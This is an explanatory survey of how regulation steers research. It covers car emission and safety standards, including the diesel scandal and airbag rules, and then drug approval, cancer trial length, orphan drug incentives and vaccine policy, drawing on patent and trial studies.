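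One likely reason is that a standard raises the return on clean research but leaves the return on engine research much as it was. A higher fuel price also makes petrol cars less attractive to buyers, so it should reduce engine research. Both Aghion and colleagues and Rozendaal and Vollebergh find signs of this. In the later study, however, the effect comes from the price before tax, and the estimates for taxes and prices change a good deal with the statistical method, while those for standards do not.

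The absence of crowding out may not hold more widely. Firms could have met every standard announced in this period with petrol and diesel cars alone, so research on better engines was still worth doing, and grey patents may have risen a little. The European Union's target of zero emissions from new cars by 2035 removes much of that incentive, but it came after the data end. The study also counts only car patents, so it would not show whether suppliers moved engineers to batteries from work outside the car industry.

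Firms with 10 percent more clean knowledge filed about 0.8 percent fewer dirty patents. A standard that adds to a firm's clean knowledge could therefore also draw it away from engines gradually, even if nothing changes at first.

Rozendaal and Vollebergh also calculate that if every country in the sample had, in 2017, adopted the target of zero emissions by 2035, firms would have filed almost 20 percent more clean patents. They estimate that governments would have had to raise fuel taxes by about two thirds to get the same result. The 20 percent figure is probably too high, because they multiply the elasticity by the whole increase in stringency, about 103 percent, which is accurate only for small changes. Compounding the effect gives an increase of about 14 or 15 percent, which is still considerable for a single policy.

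A more basic doubt is whether the standards caused the patents at all. If officials and firms both expected electric cars to improve quickly, officials might have set stricter standards and firms might have filed more patents for that reason. Rozendaal and Vollebergh cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely. Electric cars were few and expensive when Europe and the United States announced their strict targets, and California had repeatedly weakened its requirements for zero-emission cars because carmakers had failed to meet them.

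### Suppliers after the diesel scandal

Gessner (2025), in *Shifting Gears*, studies the same problem through suppliers. European law limited car manufacturers to an average of 130 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre from 2015 and 95 grams from 2020, but these limits do not apply to the firms that sell them parts. Those firms do much of the inventing, and they held 55 percent of the clean patents in Gessner's sample.

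The sample covers 339 supplier groups worldwide from 2016 to 2020. Gessner calculated the percentage by which each carmaker's average emissions exceeded the 2020 target. Gessner then used records of which suppliers made parts for which models to assign each supplier a level of exposure, based on the carmakers it had supplied before 2015.

Simply comparing suppliers' clean patents with the pressure on the carmakers they supply would be misleading. When a carmaker adds an electric model, it lowers its average emissions and buys more from suppliers that know about electric cars. Suppliers with many clean patents would then tend to work for carmakers that are close to the target, making it look as though pressure reduced clean research.

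Gessner therefore looked for a change in pressure unrelated to electric cars, and used the Volkswagen scandal of September 2015, when American regulators accused the company of cheating on emission tests for its diesel cars. Many European carmakers had relied on diesel cars to meet the carbon dioxide standard. After the scandal, the diesel share of new cars in Europe fell from over 50 percent to 34 percent in 2019, which made the standard harder to meet, especially for the carmakers that had relied on diesel most.

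On this basis, Gessner estimates that when the carmakers a supplier works for are one percentage point further from the target, the supplier files 11.2 percent more clean patents the following year. One percentage point is just under one gram per kilometre, and the increase is 1.34 patents for the average supplier. The whole increase came from the 210 suppliers that already had clean patents, and the other 129 did not respond. Path dependence therefore also affects which firms respond to a rule.

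Gessner found no significant change in dirty, grey or overall patenting, which is consistent with Rozendaal and Vollebergh. But this adds little to their evidence on crowding out, because Gessner's estimates are much less precise. The best estimates are falls of about 4 percent for dirty patents and 7 percent for grey patents, with margins of error wide enough to include a large fall or a rise.

The size of the effect on clean patents is also uncertain. The plausible range is about 2 to 20 percent, and without the diesel method the estimate is only 2.8 percent and not statistically significant. Gessner also finds that, year by year, suppliers whose carmakers had lost more of their diesel advantage were exposed to slightly less pressure, not more as expected. Gessner attributes this to carmakers under the most pressure holding on to their diesel sales. That is plausible, but it would mean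 that the fall in diesel sales was partly the carmakers' choice, which weakens the method. When Gessner compares whole five-year periods instead, the relation runs in the expected direction and the estimate is 15 percent.

Carmakers also responded by changing whom they bought from. For each percentage point a carmaker was further from the target, it became 0.27 percentage points more likely to buy from a given supplier that held car-related patents. The increase was clearest for suppliers that knew about both clean cars and efficient engines. So a European rule reached inventors elsewhere in the world through carmakers' purchasing.

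### Complying without inventing

Carmakers can meet a carbon dioxide standard in several ways that need no new technology, and each reduces the incentive to do research. Because the standard applies to an average across the cars sold, a carmaker can shift its sales toward small cars by lowering their prices and raising those of large ones. It can also make a model lighter or less powerful, or install existing fuel-saving equipment. These changes reduce emissions per kilometre, at least in official figures.

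Diesel was the main way of changing the mix in Europe, where governments had encouraged it with low fuel taxes. In 2015 diesel made up about half of new cars there, against 3 percent in the United States and less than 1 percent in China. But the European standard adjusts for weight, letting heavier cars emit more. By Gessner's figures, the average carmaker's diesel cars emitted 14 grams per kilometre less than its other cars after this adjustment, but only about 3 grams less without it, so most of diesel's advantage under the standard came from the extra allowance for heavy cars.

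Rules based on weight can also lead firms to make cars heavier. If a rule allows 4 more grams per kilometre for every extra 100 kilograms, and adding 100 kilograms to a certain car raises its emissions by 3 grams per kilometre, the heavier car pollutes more but is 1 gram closer to compliance. In Japan, the target depended on a car's weight class, so a small increase in weight could move a car into a class with an easier target. Ito and Sallee (2018) found that firms responded by adding weight, which worsened fuel economy.

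A carmaker can also improve its test results without improving the car. Reynaert and Sallee (2021) found that European manufacturers made their cars perform better in regulators' laboratory tests than on the road. Rozendaal and Vollebergh argue that this makes their own estimates too low, because stricter standards give firms more reason to game the test, and firms that can do so have less need to invent.

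In the worst known case, which involved nitrogen oxides, Volkswagen's software detected official test conditions and overrode the car's pollution controls the rest of the time, because the controls reduced performance and fuel economy. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit. Investigators later found that many other manufacturers had also cheated. Diesel cars had helped carmakers meet the carbon dioxide standard partly by breaking the rules on air pollution.

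## Seat belts, airbags and car safety standards

In 1970, American regulators told carmakers to build cars that would protect people in a crash without requiring them to do anything. In practice this meant the airbag, a cushion that fills with gas when a car hits something. Congress set strict exhaust limits the same year, which also forced technology on carmakers. By the end of the decade, nearly all new American cars had catalytic converters, but none had airbags, which became common only after 1990.

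Nobody appears to have published a study that isolates the effect of a car safety rule on research, so this case is the weakest evidence of all the cases on the direction of innovation. But the airbag rule's prospects rose and collapsed several times, and economists can compare those changes with patents.

### Fitting belts, wearing belts and automatic protection

People often confuse the rule that cars must have seat belts, the rule that people must wear them, and the rule that cars must protect occupants automatically.

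The United States has required seat belts in new cars since 1968. The rule called for little invention because the belt had already been developed. Volvo had introduced the modern three-point belt, which crosses the lap and chest, in 1959. American carmakers had fitted front belts as standard since 1964 (Nishida 1996, *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations*).

Laws on wearing seat belts apply to drivers and passengers, not carmakers, and can save lives without any new invention. In a 1984 poll cited in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), 65 percent of Americans opposed such laws. Many states passed them anyway, and belt use rose from about 14 percent in 1983 to nearly 80 percent two decades later, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*.

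The automatic protection rule was a performance standard, and the only one of these rules that required something carmakers did not already sell. Under Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 208, a car had to keep the forces on test dummies below set limits when it hit a barrier at up to 30 miles per hour, even with the dummies unbelted.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites seat belts as evidence that safety and innovation need not conflict. Seat belts are weak evidence for this, because the law only made carmakers install a device they already had.

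### A rule that kept changing

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) first set a July 1973 deadline for automatic protection in front seats. Ford asked to use an ignition interlock, which stops a car from starting until the people in front fasten their belts, and the agency agreed to allow it instead. In 1972 a federal appeals court confirmed that NHTSA could demand new technology, but it threw out the crash test for airbags and automatic belts because the test was not objective enough. The interlock remained an option, and carmakers put it in their 1974 models. Drivers were furious, and in 1974 Congress banned the interlock, along with any belt buzzer lasting more than eight seconds.

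The government issued another requirement for automatic protection in the late 1970s, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against the cancellation, remarking that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" on the airbag. Elizabeth Dole, the transportation secretary, then issued the version that lasted. It required automatic protection in 10 percent of cars for model year 1987, 25 percent for 1988, 40 percent for 1989 and all cars for 1990. The rule would lapse if states with two thirds of the population passed laws requiring seat belt use that met its criteria by April 1989. Carmakers campaigned for such laws, but too few states passed ones that qualified.

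Price alone does not explain why catalytic converters arrived so much earlier than airbags. A converter cost about $250 per car in 1975, when General Motors was selling airbags for $235 to $315 (Abeles, 2004, *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology*). General Motors said, however, that it was charging much less than the airbags cost to make.

Another explanation, from David Gerard and Lester Lave, is that carmakers had a better chance of delaying the airbag than the exhaust limits, because NHTSA could postpone its own standard while the Environmental Protection Agency needed an act of Congress. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, think this account gives too little weight to the technical difficulty, since carmakers and suppliers had to develop the airbag together.

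### Automatic belts as the cheap way to comply

Carmakers could comply with Dole's rule by installing automatic belts instead of airbags. These belts moved into place when a door closed or the driver turned on the ignition. They cost about $40 more than ordinary belts, or $150 more with a motor, while airbags cost several hundred dollars. Between 1987 and 1994, carmakers installed automatic belts in about 27 million new cars.

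Many of these belts crossed only the chest, and people still had to fasten the lap belt by hand. Some didn't, because they already felt protected. Buyers also found the belts awkward. In 1991 the head of NHTSA admitted that the agency should have required airbags together with ordinary belts.

Dole had argued that competition, fear of lawsuits and pride in the product would keep firms from choosing the cheapest option. The rule also encouraged airbags by counting a car with one as one and a half cars during the phase-in. In the 1990 model year, a third of American carmakers' cars had airbags, but only 6 percent of Japanese carmakers' cars did. Many firms did only what the rule required, as with the scrubbers that removed exactly 90 percent of the sulphur.

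### Whether buyers pay for safety

For decades the industry believed that safety did not sell. The main evidence was that General Motors, which had planned to build more than a million cars with airbags, sold only about 10,000 between 1974 and 1976. Dealers may have been more responsible for this than buyers, however. A 1976 *Wall Street Journal* survey found that dealers rarely mentioned airbags and often talked customers out of them.

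Attitudes had changed by the late 1980s. Chrysler announced in 1988 that it would put driver airbags in all its new cars by 1990. Its head, Lee Iacocca, who had fought the exhaust limits while at Ford, now appeared in television advertisements beside people who had survived crashes thanks to airbags. American carmakers' sales of cars with airbags rose from just over 400,000 in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. Japanese firms followed, and by 1992, 54 percent of the cars they sold in the United States had airbags.

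In 1991 Congress replaced the choice of methods with a technology mandate, requiring front airbags in all new cars from September 1997 and in light trucks a year later. By 1994, about 84 percent of newly registered cars already had at least one airbag.

Abeles collected several signs that buyers had begun to value safety. Fewer than 10 percent of consumers ranked it as the most important feature of a car in the 1980s, compared with about a third in the late 1990s, though different firms ran the two sets of surveys. Another study put the average buyer's willingness to pay for a driver airbag at $331 in 1991 and $512 in 1994. Abeles also found that models sold about 1,000 more cars than in the year before when airbags became standard, while the average model in the sample sold about 2,250 fewer. Abeles calls this suggestive rather than conclusive, because sales of a single model vary a lot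 for other reasons.

Demand for safety still had limits. One industry official estimated that 85 percent of buyers valued safety features highly but only 15 percent would pay for them. General Motors made antilock brakes standard on most of its cars in the 1990s but dropped them from most 2003 models to save about $160 per car.

The effects of demand and regulation are also hard to separate. Some economists have argued that airbags spread mainly because buyers wanted them, but every industry source Abeles interviewed said the rule was the main reason. Mashaw and Harfst think the airbag industry might have disappeared without NHTSA's persistence, and buyers would then never have learned that airbags work. Once Ford and others installed airbags to comply with the rule, newspapers reported on drivers who walked away from serious crashes, and other buyers wanted the same protection. If they are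 right, regulation created some of the demand for safety.

### Who developed the airbag, and when

John Hetrick filed the first patent application for a car airbag in 1952. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history supported by an insurance industry body, the crucial steps came only after William Haddon, the first federal safety administrator, began to define what a car must do to protect the people inside it. Ford and General Motors took part in the early development, but then opposed rules requiring automatic protection until airbags proved popular in the early 1990s. Parts makers also did much of the work. The Eaton Corporation, for example, supplied crash sensors for General Motors' airbags of the 1970s.

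Lee and colleagues gathered 6,357 American patents on car safety, including 2,342 on airbags and 1,483 on seat belts. They estimated how much patenting in each year differed from a few reference years, adjusting for the total number of car patents and the cost of safety equipment. The table converts some of their estimates into multiples of the reference level.

| Year | The automatic-protection rule | Airbag patents | Seat belt patents |
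|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Compliance due in 1973 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 1976 | No date in force, General Motors giving up on airbags | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1983 | Cancelled in 1981, court ruling this year | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1986 | Dole's phase-in about to begin | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1990 | All new cars must comply | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1995 | Airbags compulsory from 1997 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Airbag patents fell when the rule began to look less likely to take effect, and they did not recover as soon as Dole revived it. Seat belt patents rose first, by about 80 percent between 1984 and 1986, when carmakers were preparing their automatic belts. Airbag patents recovered from about 1988, as carmakers began to install airbags in large numbers. The rule may have drawn research toward the cheapest way to comply, and airbag research may have picked up only once there was a market. But estimates for single years are noisy, so the pattern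 is only weak evidence for this explanation.

Lee and colleagues also estimate that a 10 percent rise in the cost of safety equipment led to about 9 percent more airbag patents the next year, with no clear effect on seat belt patents. They read this as evidence that regulation prompted airbag research. The estimate is fragile because equipment cost varies only by year and nearly every year has its own term in the equation, so the result depends on the few years that don't. Equipment costs also rise when buyers choose airbags voluntarily, so they reflect demand as well as regulation.

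As with the exhaust limits, every carmaker faced the rule at once, so these patents cannot settle whether safety research crowded out other research.

### The growth of an airbag industry

The rule helped create a new industry. American cars had about two million airbags in the 1990 model year and about 18 million in the 1998 model year. The supplier TRW told NHTSA that it had invested more than $1.1 billion in airbags over the decade to 1998, including $332 million for research and development. Autoliv, a Swedish-American supplier, increased its yearly airbag sales from $164 million in 1993 to $3.2 billion in 2002, partly by merging with another airbag maker.

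Airbag patents also increased, from 270 issued in the United States in the 1980s to 3,516 between 1995 and 1999, by Abeles's count. That count may include some patents more than once because it adds up overlapping categories. Abeles considers regulation the main cause, but the timing also fits consumer demand, since most of the growth came after airbags had become a selling point.

Some later research dealt with harm caused by the first airbags. Between 1990 and 2003 airbags reportedly killed 231 people, 142 of them children or infants, often in minor crashes. The government's test had used a dummy 5 feet 9 inches tall, so a carmaker could pass without designing for smaller people. In 1998 Congress told NHTSA to require airbags that would be safer for people of all sizes, which gave inventors a new problem to solve.

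Other safety systems spread without a mandate. Antilock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, were first developed for trains and aircraft. European carmakers made them standard on almost all their cars, but by 2001 Japanese firms were installing them in only about half of the cars they sold in the United States. Traction control, which stops wheels from spinning on slippery roads, also spread through demand alone. No rule specifically required side airbags when carmakers began adding them in the late 1990s, but side-crash tests were becoming stricter. So firms will develop safety technology without a mandate, at least when buyers can see the benefit, but it may not reach every car.

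In Japan, by contrast, carmakers begin research as soon as they notice regulators working on a new standard, according to Toyota staff interviewed by Tanishita, Miyoshi and Sano for *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Vehicle Safety Regulations*. The two sides then meet privately several times, and almost all new cars comply by the time the government announces the rule. Even a study that counted patents from the announcement would miss this early research. Tanishita and colleagues classed about 30 percent of the car patents they examined as related to safety rules, but they sorted patents by keyword, so the figure does not show how many inventions the rules caused.

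### Drivers who take more risks

The best-known economic study of these rules, Sam Peltzman's *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), examines their effect on deaths rather than on research. Peltzman argued that engineers overstate how many lives safety devices save because they assume that drivers behave as before. If a crash is less likely to hurt them, people may drive faster or pay less attention. He found that highway death rates were broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking after the rules began.

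A safety device's effect on driver deaths depends on how much less carefully people drive in response. Suppose a device halves the chance that a crash kills the driver. If drivers then have 20 percent more crashes, their deaths still fall by 40 percent, because 0.5 × 1.2 is 0.6. Crashes would have to double to cancel the gain. Pedestrians, however, face the additional crashes without the device's protection. Later economists tested for this response with other data and methods, and have mostly concluded that drivers offset some but not all of the benefit.

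Peltzman asked whether safety rules save lives, which is a separate question from whether they redirect research. A rule could prompt a lot of safety research and still save few lives if drivers became careless, and a law requiring people to wear seat belts could save many lives without prompting any research. But one of Peltzman's inferences does bear on research. If drivers took more risks because their cars were safer, the standards were probably binding, meaning they gave drivers more protection than the market would have.

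### From forcing technology to recalling cars

NHTSA gradually stopped trying to force new technology into vehicles. Mashaw and Harfst trace the change mainly to the courts. Carmakers could challenge a rule before anyone had tried to comply with it, and judges wanted evidence from real use that the required technology was practical. Such evidence rarely existed for rules meant to bring new technology into use. The agency lost six of ten court cases about its rules between 1968 and 1978, including those on automatic protection and on antilock brakes for trucks. Congress added to the pressure after the interlock by giving itself the power to veto certain safety rules.

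The same courts made it easy to order recalls, in which a carmaker must repair defective vehicles. NHTSA needed only to show that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, even if nobody had been hurt. Recalls rose from about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980, and by the mid-1980s the agency had mostly stopped writing major rules. Recalls probably did less for safety than rules did, since a later government study found that the condition of the vehicle caused only 2.4 percent of crashes. Recalls encourage carmakers to make existing parts more reliable but give them little reason to invent new ones.

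When NHTSA returned to rulemaking after 2000, it mostly required technology that carmakers were already adopting. One example is electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding. In 2007 the agency required it in all new light vehicles by the 2012 model year. Carmakers had put it in 29 percent of 2006 models and planned to reach 71 percent by 2011, and 98 percent of the existing systems met the new standard. Mashaw and Harfst estimate from the trend that, even without the rule, every new car would have had it sometime between 2012 and 2015.

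A rule like this can bring a technology to cheaper cars sooner, but it gives inventors little new to aim for. Mashaw and Harfst suggest that car safety technology in the 2010s might have been almost the same without the major rules that NHTSA issued after 2002. They see advantages in this cautious approach, because rules that follow industry practice rarely end up in court and because car technology now changes faster than the agency can write standards. NHTSA has also turned to safety ratings for new cars and to voluntary agreements, such as carmakers' 2015 promise to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022. But Mashaw and Harfst doubt that these can fully replace binding standards, partly because carmakers seldom advertised safety before Congress began to regulate it in 1966.

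## Drug approval and which medicines get developed

A drug company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell a drug, whereas an American carmaker can sell a new model without government approval, and NHTSA steps in if it finds a problem. Premarket approval gives the regulator more influence over research, because the regulator decides what counts as evidence. Since the 1970s, economists have studied how it affects the number of new drugs. Evidence on which drugs companies choose to develop came later, mostly from cancer, rare diseases and vaccines.

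### What a company has to prove

A company first tests a compound in the laboratory and in animals. It then runs clinical trials, usually in three phases. In Phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose. In Phase 2, researchers look for benefits and side effects in up to a few hundred patients. In Phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Phase 3 trials provide most of the evidence for approval. By one estimate from the early 2000s, about one in five compounds that enter human trials reach the market.

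Before 1962 an American company had to show only that its drug was safe. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The new requirement protected patients from ineffective drugs, but it did not address the cause of the disaster, since the FDA had already kept thalidomide off the American market under the old safety rule.

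### Fewer new drugs after 1962

In 1973, Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the 1962 law. The table shows his counts of new drugs as yearly averages.

| Period | Drugs with a new active ingredient | All new drugs, including new combinations of existing ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–1954 | 39 | 342 |
| 1955–1958 | 42 | 394 |
| 1959–1962 | 44 | 283 |
| 1963–1966 | 17 | 137 |
| 1967–1970 | 15 | 84 |

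The number of drugs with a new ingredient fell by about 60 percent almost immediately. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, Peltzman concluded that the law cost consumers about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on all prescriptions. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a magazine profile of Peltzman, puts the net cost of illness and death at $300 to $400 million a year and says he blamed the law for doubling the cost of developing a drug.

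Economists have disagreed about what caused the fall and how much harm it did. Companies might have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s, or thalidomide might have made them and doctors more cautious even without the law. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, some economists compared American companies with British ones, which worked under different rules. Research productivity fell in Britain too, but by less, so the law probably explains part of the American fall.

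How much patients lost depends on how good the missing drugs would have been, and if most would not have worked, the loss was small. Peltzman found that the share of ineffective drugs among new ones did not fall after 1962. If he was right, the law failed to move research toward drugs that work, which was the purpose of requiring evidence of effectiveness. The effect was like that of a firm cutting its staff from 100 to 60 and its safety researchers from 20 to 12, which leaves the safety share the same. By his counts, the mix of drugs also changed little. Drugs with a new ingredient made up about 12 percent of the total before the law and 15 percent after it.

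However, the law may have changed which companies did the research. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah cite a study covering 1960 to 1980 that found regulation made research less productive at small drug companies, while large ones gained from having fewer competitors.

More recent work in this tradition also concerns the rate of innovation. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Casey Mulligan estimates that a half-year delay in approving the COVID-19 vaccines would have cost the United States about a trillion dollars. He also finds that easier approval of generic drugs, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, discourages innovation but saves consumers more than it costs them.

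### Why a long trial uses up the patent

The best evidence on the direction of drug development comes from *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015), which studied cancer trials. The paper begins with two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body. Half of them had been followed for about 13 months or less when the researchers reported a benefit, and the whole trial took 3 years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. Most such patients live for many years, so the trial took 18 years. A private company paid for the short trial, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

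An American patent lasts 20 years from filing. Drug companies file before they begin human trials, because a competitor might otherwise file first and the trials may make the compound public. Each year of testing therefore leaves the company one year less to sell the drug without competition from copies.

Budish and colleagues put this into a simple model. Let L be the number of years between filing the patent and selling the drug. Suppose that each year counts for 5 percent less than the year before, because people prefer benefits sooner and because a better drug may come along. If the drug is certain to succeed, then

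value to the company, in years of sales = (0.95^L − 0.95^20) / 0.05

value to society, in years of use = 0.95^L / 0.05

The company's formula subtracts the years after the patent expires, when copies take away its profit, though patients still benefit in those years. The table applies the formulas to the two prostate trials, assuming that the trial is the only delay.

| | 3-year trial | 18-year trial |
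|---|---|---|
| Years of patent left at approval | 17 | 2 |
| Value to the company | 10.0 | 0.8 |
| Value to society | 17.1 | 7.9 |

Since everyone prefers a drug sooner, the longer trial reduces a drug's value to society by about half, and its value to the company by more than 90 percent. If the two drugs did equal good and earned equal profit in each year of sale, and their trials cost the same, a company would in many cases develop only the one with the short trial even though society should want both. Managers who care too much about quick results would make the difference between the company's choices and society's interests larger. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much of the problem comes from impatience and how much from patents.

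Congress has partly corrected for this. Since 1984, some drugs have received an extra half year of patent life for each year in clinical trials. The extension is limited to five years and cannot leave a drug with more than 14 years of patent life after approval.

### Where the cancer trials went

To see whether companies behave this way, Budish and colleagues matched the cancer trials registered with the National Cancer Institute between 1973 and 2011 to records of how long patients with each type and stage of cancer survived. Survival time is a good guide to the length of a trial, because researchers usually have to show that patients on the new drug live longer.

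| Type of patient | Alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer has returned after treatment | Low | 17,679 |
| Cancer has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Cancer has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Cancer has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
| Trials to prevent cancer | | About 500 |

Budish and colleagues compared 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, and found about 9 percent fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was 10 percentage points higher. The pattern remained when they adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and when they compared only stages of the same cancer.

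Society also prefers to get drugs sooner, so a preference for quick trials isn't necessarily a mistake. Budish and colleagues therefore compared publicly and privately funded trials. A survival rate 10 points higher was associated with 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. So public funders also avoided long trials, but companies avoided them about one and a half times as strongly. Nearly all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded.

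This comparison has weaknesses. The registry gives no sponsor for about half of the trials. Public funders may also have favoured long trials because companies neglected them, in which case the public trials are not an independent guide to what society should want. That would change the size of the estimated distortion, but companies would still have neglected long trials.

### Blood cancers and surrogate endpoints

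Companies might also run fewer trials on early cancers because such cancers are harder to treat with drugs, or because patients have less need for new ones. To test these explanations, Budish and colleagues used a difference in how the FDA treats cancers. For leukaemia and lymphoma, which are cancers of the blood and immune system, it has long accepted blood counts and related measures as evidence that a drug works. These measures are surrogate endpoints, early signs that the regulator accepts in place of survival. They let a company finish a trial quickly even if patients live for many years. In a small sample of approvals, 92 percent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, against 53 percent for other cancers.

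Blood cancers do not show the shortage of long trials, though they should if difficult science or weak demand explained it. A survival rate 10 points higher went with about 11 percent fewer trials for other cancers, but about 12 percent more for blood cancers. At the same survival rate, blood cancers had about twice as many trials overall.

Budish and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of trials between blood cancers and other cancers among patients who die soon, for whom a surrogate endpoint saves little time. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have had more trials in this group too. This reasoning would fail only if science had made the slower blood cancers in particular easier to treat, which is possible but less likely. Budish and colleagues estimate that shortening the time to market by one year increases research by 7 to 23 percent.

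The additional trials seem to have helped patients. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for others, and the gap was largest for the patients whose trials would otherwise have been longest. If other cancers had improved as blood cancers did, five-year survival would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, which works out to about 1.07 more years of life per patient. For Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003, that adds up to about 890,000 years of life. The estimate is very rough, with a margin of error from about 70,000 to 1.7 million years. It counts all the years lost because trials are slow, including those lost to delays that nobody could have avoided.

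The approval rule for cancer drugs indirectly moves research toward patients who are close to death, because companies can show a survival benefit much sooner in them than in other patients. More generally, premarket approval favours whatever a company can demonstrate quickly under the accepted test, so a regulator can redirect research by changing the test.

The history of cancer prevention drugs fits this explanation. By 2011 the FDA had approved only six, and in every case the company had either used a surrogate endpoint or relied on mainly publicly funded trials. The FDA approved cervical cancer vaccines, for example, because they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease.

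A surrogate endpoint can also mislead. Men with more advanced prostate cancer tend to have more of a protein called PSA in their blood, but PSA does not make the cancer grow, so a drug could lower it without helping anyone live longer. If regulators approved drugs for lowering PSA, companies would have a reason to develop drugs that do so without improving patients' health. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint it considers reasonably likely to predict a benefit, provided the company runs a further trial after approval.

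Finding a reliable surrogate endpoint takes research, and a single company has little reason to pay for it because its competitors would benefit too. The American government funded the Framingham Heart Study, which followed people for decades and established that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol lead to heart disease. Later trials confirmed that lowering them helps, and the FDA accepted both as surrogate endpoints. Most of the drugs that have since reduced deaths from heart disease reached the market on that basis.

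### Paying for drugs against rare diseases

The cost of proving that a drug works also steers companies away from rare diseases, because a trial costs about as much whether the drug will have ten thousand users or ten million. Suppose a drug for a rare disease would earn $60 million before the cost of trials, and a drug for a common disease would earn $600 million. If the trials for each drug cost $40 million, a company will develop both. If the regulator asks for more evidence and the cost rises to $100 million, the company will drop only the drug for the rare disease.

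By 1982 the FDA had approved only 36 drugs for rare diseases. In 1983 Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act, which gave companies a tax credit for half the cost of such drugs' clinical trials. In the example, the credit lowers the cost of the trials to $50 million and makes the drug for the rare disease worth developing again. The Act also gave seven years of protection from competitors selling the same drug for the same disease. From 1984 it applied to any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients.

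In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, Yin (2006) compared 1,023 diseases below the threshold with 148 uncommon diseases above it, from 1981 to 1994. After the Act, the number of new trials for rare diseases rose by 68 percent relative to the comparison group. Yin notes that this figure would be too high if companies had moved money from the somewhat more common diseases to the rare ones. The study cannot measure this kind of crowding out.

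The effect lasted longer for some diseases than for others. Over the first three years, trials for rare diseases almost tripled relative to the comparison group, but the increase later fell to less than half that size. For diseases with fewer than 100,000 patients, most of the effect came in those first years, probably because companies were testing drugs they had already invented but put aside. For diseases with 100,000 to 200,000 patients, most of the increase continued. In *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (2008), the published version, Yin explains this difference by noting that a tax credit lowers costs but does not raise a drug's revenue, so it has less effect where there are few buyers.

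Companies also made common diseases count as rare by seeking approval for a small group of the patients. Yin estimates that such cases made up about a quarter of the trials the Act prompted. In at least a tenth, the company would have run the trial anyway and merely changed the label. Companies mostly divided diseases with slightly more than 200,000 patients and seldom divided rare ones, though they should have divided both if they were designing better drugs for particular groups. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs much more often than the size of the approved group would explain. This is a clear case of the circumventive innovation that Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah describe.

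The share of new American drugs that treat rare diseases rose from 5 percent in the late 1980s to 43 percent in 2023, according to Medical Xpress (2023). The Orphan Drug Act does not account for all of this increase, partly because companies developing these drugs also benefit from faster review and from surrogate endpoints that allow smaller and shorter trials.

Governments can also raise a company's revenue from a drug rather than lower its costs. In 2009 Japan reduced what patients had to pay for treatment of 17 additional rare diseases. Trials by companies rose by as much as 181 percent, according to a study by Iizuka and Uchida that the blog Healthcare Economist summarises.

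### How closely research follows the market

The effect of any such policy depends on how strongly companies respond to a bigger market. This is difficult to measure because a good drug creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided the problem by using changes in the American population, which drug companies did not cause. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people use shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people use grew.

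They found that when population and income changes made a potential market 1 percent larger, companies brought out about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs for it. Actual spending on drugs also rose by about 4 percent for each 1 percent of growth in the potential market, so the number of new drugs rose roughly in proportion to spending.

*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, by Dubois and co-authors, estimates a weaker response from worldwide data, with a 10 percent larger market leading to 2.5 percent more new drugs. If a government doubled the market for some kind of drug, Acemoglu and Linn's result implies about twice as many new drugs, while the weaker estimate implies about 19 percent more.

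Vaccines offer a more direct test because government policy determines much of the demand for them. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) examines three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 Congress protected manufacturers from lawsuits by setting up a fund to compensate children harmed by common vaccines. In 1991 the government recommended that all infants be vaccinated against hepatitis B. In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination.

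These policies affected vaccines for six groups of diseases, which Finkelstein compared with 26 other diseases. Before the policies, companies began about 0.5 trials a year for each affected disease. Afterwards they began about 1.2 more a year than they would have without the policies, judging by the comparison diseases. The increase lasted through the end of the data, and after seven years the number of approved vaccines rose as well. For every extra dollar of expected yearly revenue, companies spent about 6 cents more a year on research.

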